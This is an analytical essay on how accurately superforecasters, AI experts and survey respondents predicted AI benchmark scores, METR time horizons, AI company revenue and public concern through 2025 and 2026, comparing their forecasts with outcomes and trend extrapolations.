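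| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and in all four cases progress was faster than they expected. A single miss like this would be weak evidence that they underestimated progress, since good forecasters sometimes give 10% to things that happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as four independent misses would be, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

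The superforecasters' forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated record. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to the timing of Minerva's 50% score, which was published at about the time their first answers were due. A forecaster who thought the record was still 7% could expect a steep rise and still predict a score below 50%.

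The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

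The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the extended trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both algorithms, so the result is weak evidence about AI benchmarks in particular. Still, it suggests that simple trend extrapolation is a reasonable standard for judging human forecasts.

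### The survey for 2025

A better test came from the AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach by the end of 2025. It ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
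|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | about 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

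A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the code a system starts with, and a score of 1 matches that of an expert's solution. "After o3" means after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, halfway through the survey.

Only one of the five median forecasts was too high, and on the four benchmarks scored in percent, the average forecast was 6.5 points too low. Respondents expected enormous gains, and these mostly happened, so there is little sign here that forecasts were generally inflated.

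The respondents' stated reasons are more suggestive than the averages. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve and would soon approach the top. That is close to a pure momentum argument, and it led to the one forecast that was clearly too high. Others gave causes, such as how well programming suits reasoning models and how hard companies work to raise their scores on this benchmark. The median forecast of 88% was demanding, since all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved 87% of the problems between them.

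Respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low tended not to extrapolate. Several said only that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark because that would attract scrutiny. But only a few dozen people gave reasons, and Epoch AI read them after the results were known, when it is easy to pick out the arguments that failed.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. About 81% did over the five benchmarks together, with shares from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. People who overreacted to a trend would probably have given ranges that were too narrow as well as too high. But the ranges were optional, and fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a valid one. Those who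 did may have been more careful than the rest.

### Who answered

The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so the respondents were people who already followed AI. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in the field, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their accuracy doesn't show how well ordinary newspaper readers would have forecast the scores.

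Within this group, those who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The most committed forecasters tended to forecast too high. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3's leap came about a week after she answered. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer, who works at the project, came tenth and did worst, relative to other respondents, on SWE-bench Verified, where his forecast was too high. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, also because they forecast too high. If apparent momentum inflates anyone's forecasts, it most likely inflates theirs, since these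 forecasters watch the charts most closely. But they also beat most other respondents, so any inflation was a smaller error than the mistakes most others made.

### Wrong starting points

Several of the errors come partly from the starting score, which is a problem of record-keeping rather than psychology. The survey told respondents that the best result on Cybench was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's widely reported 71.7% didn't count under the survey's rules because the model had five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score that December was 62%. On FrontierMath, OpenAI reported 24% for o3, but the question was decided by Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was closer to 18.7%.

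The log-odds scale makes it possible to estimate how much this mattered. Each row below takes the progress that a forecast implied, measured in log-odds, and adds the same progress to the better starting score:

| Forecast | Implied progress | Better start | Forecast from there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35% to 62% | 1.11 | 45% | 71% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 71.7% to 88% | 1.06 | 62% | 83% | 80.9% |
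| FrontierMath after o3, 24% to about 50% | 1.15 | 18.7% | about 42% | 40.7% |

The correction removes almost half of the undershoot on Cybench and most of both overshoots. Respondents who began from o3's reported scores seem to have judged further progress about right but added it to a starting score that was too high. The SWE-bench row applies to only some of them, because others reasoned from 55%, the figure on the original form, which AI Digest updated several weeks after the survey opened.

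The FrontierMath figures come from splitting the respondents by date. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before o3 was about 30 points below the eventual result, which puts that forecast at roughly 11%, and that the median afterwards was about 10 points above the result. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the analysis calls this slight overupdating and admits to the same mistake. In May 2025 the researcher expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable.

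The o3 announcement, which came while the survey was running, is the closest thing in the available evidence to an experiment on AI momentum. It is still far from a clean one, because different people answered before and after it, and o3 raised the current level as well as adding a steep gain. Before the announcement, the median respondent expected the top score to rise from 2% to about 11%, a gain of 9 points. Afterwards, the expected gain was 26 points, from 24% to about 50%, which looks like a momentum effect. In log-odds, however, the expected progress fell from about 1.8 to 1.2, so the higher starting level is more than enough to explain the higher forecasts. Whether the forecasts show a momentum effect therefore depends on the scale, and log-odds are not very reliable either at a score of 2%, where a handful of problems can double the result.

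### Outcomes that depend on the testers

The recorded outcomes are less certain than they look in a table. The RE-Bench result is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had run Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on them, and either might have scored higher, which would make a nearly perfect forecast too low. The 82% on Cybench comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had rebuilt from the original 40. If Anthropic had withheld its score on a hacking benchmark, as some respondents expected, the recorded result might have been closer to their forecasts.

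OSWorld changed while forecasts of its scores were being graded. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and then corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median respondent's error. A forecast's measured error also depends on the contest's rules. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH by August 2023 when it could run code. The contest's rules excluded calculators, so the official figure was 69.6%. A forecaster who predicted GPT-4's abilities correctly but misread that rule could have been off by about 15 points.

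### Comparison with a mechanical extrapolation

An error of any size can be split into two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − warranted forecast) + (warranted forecast − outcome)

The first part is distortion, and the second is the trend failing to continue, which no reader could have avoided by reading the chart better. Separating them requires an extrapolation made from the data available at the time, before anyone knew the result.

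Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published one in February 2025, a few weeks after the survey closed. Their method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of leading models over time. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The second step fits an S-curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

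rating = *c* × release date + *d*

score = σ(*e* × rating + *f*)

The line can keep rising because ratings have no maximum, while the S-curve keeps the predicted score below 100%. Pimpale and colleagues first tested six methods on older data by fitting each one to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The method they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to release dates. Some test periods were only two months long, so these tests give little evidence of how well the method predicts further ahead.

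They made one forecast for a single simple harness and another for the best harnesses that anyone had published. The second is the right comparison, since the survey asked for the best score by any system. The difference is large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. For January 2026 the method gave:

| Benchmark | Survey median | Extrapolation | Outcome | Distortion | Error of the extrapolation |
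|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | +1 | +6.1 |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% | −4 | −16 |

The respondents and the formula made nearly the same forecasts and therefore nearly the same errors. The trend accounts for about six-sevenths of the overshoot on SWE-bench Verified and four-fifths of the undershoot on Cybench. On both benchmarks, the respondents stayed within 4 points of what a standard curve implied, so it would be wrong to conclude from the outcomes alone that they were too excited about SWE-bench Verified and too timid about Cybench.

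The comparison is imperfect because the extrapolation used slightly newer data than most respondents had, and a different forecasting model would give a different standard. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their extrapolation was probably too conservative, because it relied mostly on AI models that predated the new reasoning methods. Its overshoot on SWE-bench Verified is more surprising given that warning. The median response can also match the extrapolation when individual responses don't, if overreactions and underreactions cancel out. The case is therefore good evidence that this group's forecasts weren't distorted overall, but weaker evidence about any one reader.

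RE-Bench shows why departing from an extrapolation can be wise. For January 2026, the method gave 0.73 and the survey's median was 1.1, an apparent distortion of 0.37, but the actual score was 1.13. The extrapolation used runs in which METR had put little effort into improving the models' performance. The 0.61 that respondents saw came from giving Claude 128 attempts at each task and keeping the best. Respondents knew that people would work hard to raise the score.

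### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts of METR's time horizon allow a second comparison, and this one points to trend damping. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours, and 255 days remained:

horizon = 1.5 hours × 2^(255 / doubling time in days)

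| Source | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 255 days |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours | 196.5 days |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | 130.8 days |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 11 hours | 88.6 days |

The three groups' forecasts imply longer doubling times than METR's slowest trend, and much longer ones than its recent trends. This comparison assumes that 80% horizons double as fast as the 50% horizons to which METR fitted its trends. Some caution was reasonable, because a record may be partly luck. But if apparent momentum had raised the forecasts of readers of this chart, even superforecasters would probably not have predicted slower growth than the seven-year average.

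The forecasts soon looked too low. When the survey closed, with almost eight months of the forecast period left, Claude Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours, had passed the public's median and come close to the other two. GPT-6 Astra was reported in November to have a 50% horizon of about a working week, so the best system has probably now passed all three medians, although METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

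In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of December. After Claude Opus 4.6's result the next month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours. Besides the noisy horizon estimate, she cited the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and that agents elsewhere had written web browsers and compilers that would take people weeks or months.

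Her first forecast was too low if the estimate of 40 hours for Astra is roughly right. Her revised forecast is harder to judge. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in early September would grow to about 85 hours by the end of December. That is closer to her revised forecast than to her original one, so her apparently large reaction to a single model was mostly a correction in the right direction.

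Cotra's ECI forecast was close to the trend line. The best score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives 169.5 for December, and she forecast 169. Astra's score of about 166 in September was a couple of points ahead of that pace, but Epoch AI's revisions to the scale make such a small difference hard to interpret. The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated their survey for 2026. It closed on January 25, and its questions about the year's scores can't be graded until the year is over.

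### Scores and effects

The people who predicted benchmark scores well in the 2025 survey did much worse at predicting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the result.

Part of this error again comes from the starting point. The survey gave a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from Epoch AI's figure gives about $22 billion, which removes 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of nearly 4.8, while many respondents were extrapolating a trend of two or three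 times a year.

By contrast, respondents' forecasts of public concern were too high. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a small round number. Those who gave much higher figures expected job losses and safety fears to draw wide public attention within the year.

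Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Giving a 30% chance to one event that then happened is not a serious error, but the respondents' reasons were partly wrong. They doubted that models would give meaningful help to people without expertise, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so by the end of 2025.

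Forecasts of real-world effects erred in both directions, so no single adjustment for hype or timidity would have corrected them. Cotra was too high on nearly every benchmark, but her revenue forecast of $17 billion was barely above the median respondent's. Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmarks have a longer and better record to extrapolate from, whereas forecasters of revenue or public concern had only a few rough figures, at least one of which was out of date.
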